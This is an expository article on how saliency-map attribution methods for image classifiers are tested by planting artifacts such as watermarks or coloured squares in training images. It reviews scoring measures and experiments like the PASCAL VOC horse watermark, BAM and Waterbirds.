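# Planted artifacts as ground truth for testing saliency maps

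## Saliency maps and why they are hard to check

A saliency map is an array the size of an image that scores each pixel by its importance to one prediction of an image classifier. Displayed with high scores bright, it is meant to show at a glance which part of a photograph led a neural network to the label "horse". Researchers in medical imaging and other fields use these maps to look for networks that give right answers for wrong reasons. For ordinary photographs, though, nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used, so nobody can tell whether the map is right. One remedy is to plant a mark in the training images so that it predicts the label, train a network on them, and check whether the map highlights the mark.

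### From class scores to pixel scores

Most of these classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic units with weights learned from labelled examples. For an image $x$, the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution method produces a saliency map from a trained network and an input. Many such methods exist, and they disagree because "importance" has no single mathematical meaning.

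The oldest of the common ones uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of each pixel's weight settles how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score. Their map takes, for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$:

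$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot. Gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives jump about between images that a person could not tell apart, and they proposed averaging the gradient maps $M_c$ of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

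$$M_{\mathrm{smooth}}(x) = \frac{M_c(x+\epsilon_1) + M_c(x+\epsilon_2) + \dots + M_c(x+\epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, with a separate random value for every pixel. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Gradients have another weakness, saturation. Once the horse score has levelled off, a slightly darker mane adds nothing to it, so the derivative at the mane is close to zero even if the score would collapse without the mane. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, for instance a black one, to the real image:

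$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Because of the factor in front of the integral, every black pixel scores zero when the baseline is black, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, however much the network depends on it.

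Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also shares out a total. It starts with the class score at the output and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Total relevance is conserved along the way, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. In practice, users choose among variants. One adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved.

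Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes three steps: computing the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averaging that gradient over all positions to get one weight per map, and taking the weighted sum of the maps with its negative values set to zero. The result, stretched to the size of the image, is a soft blob with no fine detail.

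The remaining methods change the image and measure how the output changes. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes occlusion, which slides a grey patch over the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. LIME cuts the image into segments, blanks out random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The model's coefficients are the segments' scores. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. Software can only approximate that average for an image.

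Each of these is a true statement about some mathematical property of the network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a reader needs justification for treating that property as "what the network used".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful if it matches what the network used, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) stress in *AttributionLab* that a map may look reasonable while the network relies on something else, and that a map that looks absurd may be faithful.

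Early researchers could judge saliency maps by little more than whether they looked plausible. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they entered a method based on their maps in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without bounding boxes. This result shows that the maps help locate objects, but not that the network used those pixels to classify them. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged the lack of ground truth and compared methods by eye, partly by checking whether the highlights stayed on the object of interest. They also allowed that the noise in gradient maps might accurately reflect a network's dependence on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would make the maps less accurate.

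Scoring a map against boxes that people have drawn around the objects puts a number on this judgement, but it is still the same judgement. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, divided the average positive relevance outside the box by the average inside it. They assumed that LRP's maps were correct and used the ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on the background. Someone who uses the same boxes to grade attribution methods assumes instead that the classifier uses the object, and so treats a high ratio as a fault in the map. The ratio alone can't show which assumption is wrong.

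In their boat example, LRP put most of the relevance on the water below the boats, and a benchmark of bounding boxes would count that against LRP. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues gave the same type of classifier a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, and it returned "aeroplane". The classifier probably did rely on the water, so the map with the bad box score was probably the better one. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) has a case of the reverse error. One of its networks tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour, yet the network's saliency maps highlight the face and body, where a viewer would hope to see them highlighted.

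### Deleting the pixels that score highest

A test of faithfulness has to involve the network. The usual one is deletion: if the map is right, destroying the pixels with the highest scores should hurt the prediction most. In the version of Bach and colleagues, the experimenter ranks the regions of the image by score, replaces the top region with random noise, records the new output, goes on to the next region, and so on for $I$ steps. With $f(x)$ for the original output and $x^{(i)}$ for the image after $i$ deletions, the map's grade is

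$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\right)$$

and a larger $A$ is better. LRP's rankings beat random ones on this measure, which is some evidence that they carry information about the classifier.

Zhou and colleagues point to a flaw that more careful handling of the noise cannot fix. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two features, $a$ and $b$, is present and 0 only if both are missing, and an image contains both. Deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1, so that feature seems useless. Let $c$ be a patch of irrelevant background. A map that ranks the three $a, b, c$ produces drops of 0, 1 and 1, so $A = 2/3$. The rankings $a, c, b$ and $c, a, b$ both produce drops of 0, 0 and 1, so $A = 1/3$. These two maps get the same score, even though the first ranks a feature the network uses highest and the second ranks the background highest.

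Occlusion has a related problem. Google PAIR trained a network that recognised cats by a watermark in the corner. Covering the corner with a large box changed the prediction. But with a finer grid, the occlusion map no longer highlighted the corner, because covering one small cell left the rest of the watermark visible.

Deletion also produces images unlike any the network met in training, so the output may change mainly because the altered image is unfamiliar, not because the feature is gone. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours, and added channels that respond erratically to any other colour. They conclude from experiments of this kind that the usual perturbation tests of faithfulness are unreliable. Retraining the network on images with the pixels already removed avoids this problem, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the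 retrained network can switch to a different feature. If that feature predicts the label as well as the one the first network used, accuracy holds up and the test rejects a correct map.

### Shortcuts and the watermark on the horses

Saliency maps matter mostly because of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not where the network will be used. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) mentions chest tubes and the markers of portable X-ray machines, which a network may pick up in place of signs of disease. Ordinary test accuracy will not expose a shortcut if the test images come from the same source as the training images.

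A case from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, made the danger vivid and suggested the idea of planting marks. Bach and colleagues reported it in 2015, and Lapuschkin and colleagues gave a fuller and better-known account in 2019. Both papers compared a deep network, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two classifiers were nearly level on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

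LRP placed the deep network's relevance on the horse and rider, but it placed the Fisher vector classifier's in the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the makers of the benchmark had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where photographs of horses very often had a watermark. Organisers and contestants had missed the tags for years.

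Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse image. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". They called this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions.

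The model that relied on the watermark in this experiment was a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep network as retellings often say. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models partly to the Fisher vector design, which divides the image into areas and gives each its own set of inputs, so that a mark always in the same corner is easy to pick up. They also attribute it partly to what the deep network had already learned about animals from ImageNet. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) later repeated the experiment with a deep network trained on the same benchmark and found high relevance on the watermark in a horse image.

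The deep network of 2019 was also trained with augmentation, which means cropping, flipping, scaling or recolouring images during training, usually at random. Here a fixed procedure brought each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, took crops of 227 by 227 from the four corners and the centre, and added a mirror image of each, making ten copies in all. Mirroring moved a tag in the bottom left corner to the right in half the copies, and some crops cut off the outer 29 pixels, where the tag might have been. The procedure also introduced a new shortcut, because it made pictures square by repeating their border pixels to fill the margins, and the network learned to treat the resulting plain blue strips as a sign of an aeroplane.

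In 2019 the horse case looked like a clear success for LRP, though Clark and colleagues have since disputed that reading. A map had pointed to a fault that years of accuracy tables had not revealed, and editing the pictures confirmed it. Much of the evidence came from the editing, which showed that the model relied on the feature, meaning that its output changed when the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. The map suggested where to edit. One lucky find also can't be used to estimate how often LRP misses shortcuts. Nobody can count the ones it missed in PASCAL VOC because, as Zhou and colleagues observe of natural datasets generally, the correlations the method should find are unknown.

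A planted artifact is a patch, logo, texture or other mark that an experimenter adds to images so that it predicts the label. Because the experimenter knows where the mark is, its pixels supply a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that a correct saliency map should highlight. Zhou and colleagues introduce the idea with an imaginary cancer centre that stamps the time in the top left corner of its X-rays, so that the stamp correlates with the disease. They then propose deliberately adding such a mark to clean images. Google PAIR's cat network is a small working example. Every cat in its training set had a watermark in the corner, and on pictures without watermarks the network returned "dog" almost every time.

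## The argument of the artifact test and how it is scored

Suppose that every cat in a training set has a logo in the corner and no dog has one. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, an attribution method produces a map for one of the cats, and the map leaves the logo dark. To conclude that the map is wrong, an experimenter needs four premises:

1. The artifact predicts the label.
2. The trained network relies on the artifact.
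3. The evidence that the network uses lies in the artifact's pixels.
4. A faithful map puts its score where that evidence lies.

If all four premises hold, a map that misses the artifact is unfaithful. The argument is valid, so anyone defending the map has to reject a premise, and there are decent grounds for rejecting each of them.

The experimenter makes premise 1 true by construction, at least in the image files. The images that reach the network can differ, because random cropping may cut the logo out of some of them and weaken the correlation.

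Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because a network trained on pictures of cats with logos may learn the animal, the logo, both, or some trace that the editing left elsewhere in the picture. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network trained on X-rays with timestamps could rely entirely on medical signs, as a doctor would, and a correct map would then not highlight the timestamp. They avoid this problem by scrambling the original labels so that only the planted mark predicts the scrambled labels.

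Premise 3, which concerns location, can fail even when a network clearly relies on the logo. The network's evidence for "dog" is an empty corner, so the ground-truth mask must include that corner even in pictures without a logo. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which includes every pixel that any of the manipulations could have changed. Evidence may also lie in several places at once. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, imagine a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. They also train real networks on small black images that can contain a letter, a large box and a small box. One network uses the small box when the large box is present and the letter when it is absent, so an outline around any single object is the wrong mask for some of its predictions. The absence of the large box is also evidence,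 but no particular pixels can be highlighted for it because the boxes appear at random positions.

Premise 4 concerns maps rather than networks. Attribution methods compute different quantities, and saturation can bring the gradient at the logo close to zero even when the network uses the logo. Zhou and colleagues reply that methods may differ over exact values, but any method that highlighted features the network ignored completely would give a bad explanation. This seems right, and the artifact test needs little more. Suppressors complicate the test. A suppressor carries no information about the label but helps the network cancel noise in a feature that does. The network uses the suppressor, so a faithful map should highlight it, but a person looking for shortcuts would call that a false alarm.

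### Two kinds of ground truth

In the example, either the cat's face or the logo is enough to work out the label in the training data, but the network may use only one of them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, accordingly distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. Only the second can be used to test faithfulness. If the network has learned only the logo, a map that shows only the logo is faithful, even though it omits the face, which also predicts the label in the training data.

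They define the second kind by intervention. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$, and let $x \setminus S_j$ be the same image with component $S_j$ removed. The true importance of the component is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

With a planted artifact, the experimenter doesn't have to invent replacement pixels, because the original picture can be restored. Redundancy is still a problem, as it is for deletion. If the face alone is enough for the model to predict "cat", $g_j$ is zero for the logo. In that case, adding the logo to a picture of a dog is a better check.

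Researchers disagree about when ground truth from the data can be used to test an explanation's fidelity to the network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, accepts such tests if the dataset allows exactly one rationale for the label. *XAI-Units* (2025) is stricter and accepts ground truth from synthetic data only when the experimenter also builds the model by hand, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well (the Rashomon effect).

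*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) is more lenient. Its test images show one of six geometric shapes on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds come from the same distribution for all six classes, so the paper assumes that the network's evidence coincides with the shape. This design rules out the background as a clue to the label, but it does not establish which part of the shape the network uses, since one corner is enough to tell a triangle from a circle. Scores outside the shape therefore count against a map, but low scores along part of the shape's outline do not necessarily count against it.

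The stricter position also has a drawback. Handmade networks have known workings, but nobody uses them for practical tasks such as reading X-rays, and an attribution method might behave differently on a network that learned from examples. Planting an artifact lets the experimenter test a trained network, but the experimenter must still prove premise 2.

### Scoring a map

The most direct score is attribution share, the fraction of the map's total absolute score that falls inside the region of interest. If pixel $i$ has score $s_i$, the image has $D$ pixels, and $F$ is the region, then

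$$\mathrm{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this Attr%. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call much the same quantity "relevance mass accuracy", and Kim and colleagues call theirs "Attribution Focus Level". The absolute values matter for methods such as LRP and integrated gradients, which give negative scores to evidence against a class. With the signs removed, the share measures whether the map gives the region any role, for or against the class.

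The share of a map's score that falls inside the artifact should be judged against the share of the image that the artifact covers. A 32 by 32 pixel artifact in a 224 by 224 image covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or 2.04%, so about 2.04% of the score would fall there if the map were random noise. A share of 40% is 19.6 times that. At that share, the average pixel inside the artifact scores 32 times as much as the average pixel outside, although 60% of the total score still lies outside.

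Relative importance builds this correction into the formula. Clark and colleagues divide the mean absolute score in the region by the mean over the whole image:

$$\mathrm{relative\ importance}(F) = \frac{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|} = \frac{\mathrm{share}(F)}{|F|/D}$$

Chance is now 1 whatever the size of the artifact, but the maximum still depends on size. It is 49 for the square above and about 8.3 for the watermark of Clark and colleagues, which covers 1,983 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. For that watermark, a relative importance of 2 corresponds to a share of 24%. The correction can also make a high share less impressive. Zhou and colleagues report that SHAP put an average of 69% of its score in the right region, but their regions covered an average of 40% of the image, and dividing one average by the other gives only 1.7 times chance.

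The pointing game scores only the brightest pixel of a saliency map. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) count a hit if that pixel lies on the object and a miss otherwise, and accuracy is the fraction of attempts that are hits. They widen the target by 15 pixels on every side so that coarse maps are not at a disadvantage. For a 32 by 32 artifact away from the border, that margin would raise the chance of a random hit from 2.0% to 7.7%.

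Their results on photographs also show why chance is sometimes the wrong comparison. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. LRP scored 68.1% on one of their classifiers. Putting an artifact in a corner removes the advantage of pointing at the centre, but if it is always the same corner, always pointing there scores 100%.

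One of their failures illustrates the difference between the two ground truths. A classifier's map for "sink" highlighted the tap, which the paper attributes to sinks and taps usually appearing together in the training photographs. If so, the pointing game penalized a map that correctly showed what the classifier used, as scoring against bounding boxes can. Arras and colleagues raise this objection to the pointing game in general.

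A less drastic alternative is to take the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and count how many lie in the region. Dividing by $k$ gives precision, and dividing by the size of the region gives recall. If $k$ is smaller than the region, recall can't reach 100%. For example, the top 0.5% of a 224 by 224 map is 251 pixels, so even if all of them fall on the 32 by 32 artifact, precision is 100% but recall is only about 25%. Setting $k$ to the number of pixels in the region makes precision and recall equal, and Arras and colleagues call this shared value "relevance rank accuracy".

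Kim and colleagues also report intersection over union, which is the area where the top pixels and the object overlap, divided by the total area they cover. When $k$ equals the size of the object and a fraction $h$ of the top pixels fall on it, this is $h/(2-h)$. Their threshold of 0.5 therefore requires two thirds of the top pixels to be on the object. Arras and colleagues object that the measure rewards maps for covering the whole object, when the network may need only part of it.

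These scores can differ sharply for the same map. For example, a map might give every pixel of the 32 by 32 artifact a value of 10 and every other pixel a value of 1.

| Score | Random map | Map with a faint haze | All score on the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | about 2% | 17% | 100% |
| Relative importance | about 1 | 8.4 | 49 |
| Pointing game | hit in about 2% of images | hit | hit |
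| Top 1,024 pixels in the artifact | about 2% | 100% | 100% |

A viewer would see a bright square on a dark background and have no doubt what the map indicated. Yet 83% of the total attribution lies outside the square, because the scores of the 49,152 faint pixels there add up. The pointing game has the opposite weakness, since one stray pixel with a score of 11 would turn the hit into a miss while barely changing the attribution share.

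Researchers have not agreed on a threshold below which a map "misses" the artifact. Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 100% when the network uses only the planted mark, as the premises strictly imply. Kim and colleagues require only more than 50%, which is much harder to reach for their small box, covering 0.4% of the image, than for a watermark covering 10%.

Some methods could not reach 100% on the square artifact even in principle. In a Grad-CAM map from a layer of 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. If the only active cell lies exactly over the artifact, enlarging the map by linear interpolation spreads the score and leaves 56% of it inside the artifact, or somewhat more at the border of the image. A share of 50% is therefore close to the best such a map can do, but low resolution does not explain the same share in a map that scores every pixel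 separately.

### Google PAIR's cats and dogs

The 2022 demonstration by Google PAIR is about the simplest instance of the test. It uses three networks, trained with watermarks on all, half, or none of the cat images. To score a saliency map, Google PAIR squares the gradients, takes the pixels with the highest 0.5% of values, and calculates the fraction of them inside the smallest rectangle around the watermark. It does this for images of cats and dogs, each with and without the watermark.

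The network trained without watermarks labelled all the cats and nearly all the dogs correctly, so adding a watermark made little difference to it. The network trained with watermarks on every cat mistook unmarked cats for dogs and tended to mistake marked dogs for cats. Those errors are good evidence for premise 2 that doesn't depend on the maps. Most of the top pixels fell in the watermark's rectangle, as the argument implies. The maps were less clear for unmarked images, and for a few unmarked cats that the network had mistaken for dogs, they did not highlight the corner at all.

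The network trained with watermarks on half the cats is the hardest to interpret. When it mistook a watermarked dog for a cat, most of the top pixels lay in the watermark. It also mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, but very few of the maps for those cats highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Google PAIR attributes this to saliency maps being poor at showing that something is missing. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the network, which had learned from the animals as well as the watermarks, may instead have misjudged the unmarked cats because it had learned to recognize cats poorly. In that case, the maps would be correct in not highlighting the corner. Because the demonstration has only one network for each proportion of watermarked cats, it cannot show which explanation is correct.

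A later experiment, with horses and zebras, varied the proportion of watermarked training images more finely. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) ranks twelve kinds of image segment by the average score that a variant of LRP gives them, and compares the watermark's rank with the difference in accuracy between watermarked and clean test images. As the proportion rose past 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy went from 3.6% to 50%. At 50%, the network relied only on the watermark and classified every clean image as a horse.

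The paper counts the early rise in rank as an advantage, since the maps drew attention to the watermark when accuracy had barely moved. This is fair if the goal is to find shortcuts. But a measure that hardly changes while the accuracy difference grows fourteenfold is a poor guide to how much a network relies on the watermark.

### Two readings of every score

A low score may mean that the map is bad, or that the network never used the artifact and the map correctly omits it. Either could explain the result for the half-watermarked network's unmarked cats. The experimenter has to edit the pictures to test directly whether the network relies on the artifact, because more maps would be open to the same doubt.

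A high score may mean that the map is faithful, or that the attribution method marks anything conspicuous, regardless of what the network learned. The four premises imply that a faithful map will highlight the artifact, but they don't rule out an unfaithful map that highlights it too. A filter that traces sharp edges, for example, could pass the test without using the network at all. Clark and colleagues trained networks on photographs without any watermark, added one to the test images, and still found elevated scores on the watermark from all five attribution methods they tried. Their comparison depends on a control model, which is a network trained where the artifact is absent or uninformative. If the control model's map of the same picture highlights the artifact just as strongly, the high score is no evidence that the first network's map reflects what that network learned.

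## The network may learn the object, the artifact, both, or a trace of the editing

In the example of the cats with logos, at least four rules classify all the training pictures correctly. Their classifications differ only on pictures outside the training set.

| What the network uses | Cat with logo | Dog without logo | Cat without logo | Dog with logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | cat | dog | cat | dog |
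| Logo only | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| Either is enough for "cat" | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| "Cat" needs both | cat | dog | dog | dog |

Premise 2 fails if the network uses only the animal. If either the animal or the logo is enough for the network's prediction, a faithful map may highlight both, and the highlighted animal will count as an error if the ground-truth mask covers only the logo. Real networks produce graded scores and blend these rules, but the table helps interpret the experiments.

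### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used the background as the artifact. They put every bird on a sky and every dog on a bamboo forest, and trained a small eight-layer network to tell birds from dogs. They then tested it on skies and bamboo forests without animals, and it gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time. They took this as proof that it had learned the background, and drew a ground-truth mask with all the importance there.

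The 97% shows that the network uses the background and can do without the animal, but not that it ignores the animal when there is one. Zhou and colleagues trained their own network on the same data and found high accuracy on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on the two together. Either cue was enough, so the mask gives zero importance to animal pixels that the network can use. They report no figures and did not test the original network, but nothing in the original set-up would have stopped that network from learning the animals too.

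The network's success on animals without backgrounds is hard to explain unless it had learned something about the animals' pixels. If it had failed, the unfamiliarity of those images might have been the reason.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned four pretrained networks on Waterbirds, a similar data set in which the kind of bird usually matches the kind of background. In their most skewed version, 127 of every 128 training pictures had the matching background. The networks misclassified between 10.9% and 25.3% of test pictures with random backgrounds. A network that used only the background would be wrong about half the time, if both kinds of background are equally common, so all four were still using the birds. Adebayo and colleagues allowed no exceptions, which probably made their network rely more on the background.

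Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with the mask, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and was near zero for random noise. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. They count the results as evidence that the methods find the background. But nobody can say how much of the gap between 0.70 and 1 is error, because part of it may come from the map correctly marking the animal as important.

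Their second mask weights the first by the method's own map of the bare background, so it mostly tests whether the method produces a similar map after an animal is added. Every method scored at least 0.78 on it. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, rose from 0.075 with the first mask to 0.98 with the second.

The experiment can therefore detect when a map misses the background, but it can't show that a map is wrong to highlight the animal. Later work has the same problem. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) followed Adebayo and colleagues in building a model with a known spurious correlation. In one of its examples, integrated gradients highlighted both the object and the blue sky, while a variant called SG-IG-SQ highlighted the sky. The paper judges the variant the most promising for exposing the correlation. SG-IG-SQ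 may be a good choice for finding shortcuts, but if the network had also learned the object, the map that highlighted both was more faithful.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed 54 people predictions and maps from dog-breed classifiers and asked whether they would recommend the classifiers for sale. For the classifier trained on spurious backgrounds, most participants said the maps did not highlight what they expected. Some recommended it anyway, and the median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the attribution method.

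### Crossing objects with scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found a way to remove the redundancy. Their benchmark, BAM, pastes objects from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, into scenes from MiniPlaces. It has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. The object is a third to a half the size of the scene and is placed at random. Every object is equally common in every scene, so a dog doesn't help a network tell whether the scene is a bedroom or a corn field. Yang and Kim train two networks on the same pictures, one to name the objects and the other to name the scenes.

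The object network scored 91.1% on the full pictures and 93.1% when plain grey replaced the scene. The scene network scored 94.0%, and 95.5% with the objects removed. So each network can classify pictures without the other's cue. Yang and Kim see further confirmation in the object network's fall to 9.7% on empty scenes and the scene network's fall to 9.8% on objects against grey. Zhou and colleagues object that such failures may occur because the pictures are unfamiliar. A simpler objection is that an empty bedroom contains no information about which object used to be in it, so with ten classes any network would have scored about 10%, whatever it had learned.

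BAM does not demand that a map ignore the unimportant cue altogether. Its main measure, the model contrast score, is a difference between the two networks:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Here $G$ is the average score of the object's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, over correctly classified pictures. A good method should give a large positive value. This assumes only that objects matter more to the network that classifies them, which is much safer than assuming that they don't matter to the other network at all. The drawback, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, is that the measure compares models instead of grading an explanation on its own. A method could rank the two networks correctly and still be badly wrong about both.

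A second measure uses only the scene network and counts how often the object gets a lower score than the patch of scene it covers. Yang and Kim justify this by showing that removing the object raised the network's confidence in 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly. But the object may have been pulling the output away from the right answer, in which case a map that scores influence in either direction could be right to highlight it. Removing the object also uncovers the scene behind it, so the rise in confidence could come from either change or both.

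In a further experiment, Yang and Kim reintroduce the redundancy by pasting dogs into every picture of some scene classes and none of the others. They train ten scene networks, with dogs in one to ten classes, and test each on bamboo forests, which always had dogs in training. The network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests classified 97% of bamboo forest pictures correctly with the dog and 78% without it.

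Zhou and colleagues criticise this design because the scene predicts the label perfectly, so the network can ignore the dog. They are right that it can, but this network did rely on the dog, as the loss of 19 points shows. It had also learned the bamboo well enough to recognise most of the forests without a dog.

Yang and Kim expect the dog to matter less as it appears in more classes, and they grade attribution methods on whether the dog's scores fall accordingly. But in their own results, the effect of the dog on accuracy is closer to a step than a gradual decline. Removing the dog lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 points when dogs appear in up to six classes, and by practically nothing from seven classes on. The dog's scores in a faithful map therefore need not decline smoothly either.

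### Seams, sharpness and compression

If the map should find a planted artifact, such as a logo, the network may learn the object instead. BAM's object network carries a different risk, because the map should find a pasted object and the network may learn traces of the pasting instead. A cut-out has an edge where the lighting changes abruptly. Because it comes from another photograph, it may also be sharper or blurrier than its surroundings after resizing, or have different compression marks.

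Crossing the objects with the scenes removes part of this danger. Every picture in BAM's main set has a pasted object, so the presence of a seam doesn't reveal the class, though its shape can. Zhou and colleagues note that a background with a dog-shaped hole in it is very informative about the dog, so even when a map highlights only the background, the network may be using the dog's outline. If dogs are pasted only into bamboo forests and nothing is pasted into the other nine scenes, any sign of pasting identifies a bamboo forest as reliably as the dog does.

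In the bird and dog pictures, both animals are pasted in, but the dogs come from one collection of photographs and the birds from another. If the collections differ consistently in sharpness or compression, that difference would also predict the label, and a network could do well on "animals alone" partly because of it. This would not justify the background-only mask, because the difference would lie in the animals' pixels.

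Networks can learn marks that faint. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They made one fixed pattern of weak, barely visible noise for each class in a pair and added it to 30% of that class's training pictures. The networks did very well on test pictures with their own class's pattern and poorly on those with the other class's pattern. A fixed noise pattern differs from a compression trace, but both are faint and can cover the whole picture.

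Adding even a simple logo can leave traces of editing elsewhere in the picture. Suppose a script adds a logo to the cpictures of cats and saves them again as JPEGs, but leaves the dogs' files unchanged. The second compression slightly alters pixels throughout the cats' pictures. The joint effective region is then nearly the whole image, and a map that doesn't highlight the logo might be right. Scrambling the labels, as Zhou and colleagues do, stops the network from relying on the animal but not on the compression. The experimenter has to put every picture through the same steps, with or without a logo.

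### What makes a network prefer the artifact

The more training pictures have the artifact, the more the network tends to rely on it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, measured this with dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10. They added a coloured square to the lower right corner of a proportion of the dog pictures in the training set, and trained a small network from scratch for each of 17 proportions from 0% to 100%. They tested each network on dogs without the square and on ships with it.

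As the proportion of training dogs with the square rose, the network soon began to classify ships with the square as dogs, but it kept recognising plain dogs until almost all the training dogs had the square. Over a wide middle range, then, either the square or the dog itself was enough for the network to classify an image as "dog". An experimenter who tested only the marked ships would see strong reliance on the square and might wrongly conclude that the network had not learned dogs.

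Bacha and George also mapped which pixels in the training pictures had the most influence on a test prediction. The share of the most influential pixels that fell inside the square rose with the proportion of marked dogs. Some of that rise may have occurred just because more of the training pictures had a square to highlight.

A network can learn an artifact that appears in a minority of the training pictures if the artifact is simple enough. In a second version of their experiment, Dagaev and colleagues drew a three-pixel line in the upper left corner of 30% of the training pictures, red for one class and blue for the other. The network also had to learn the objects, because 70% of the pictures had no line. Yet its accuracy was low when a test picture had the other class's line. Even a network with a single layer of four filters before its output could pick up the lines. Using only this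 small network's confidence, Dagaev and colleagues could tell whether a picture had a line 91.5% of the time, while always guessing "no line" would be right 70% of the time.

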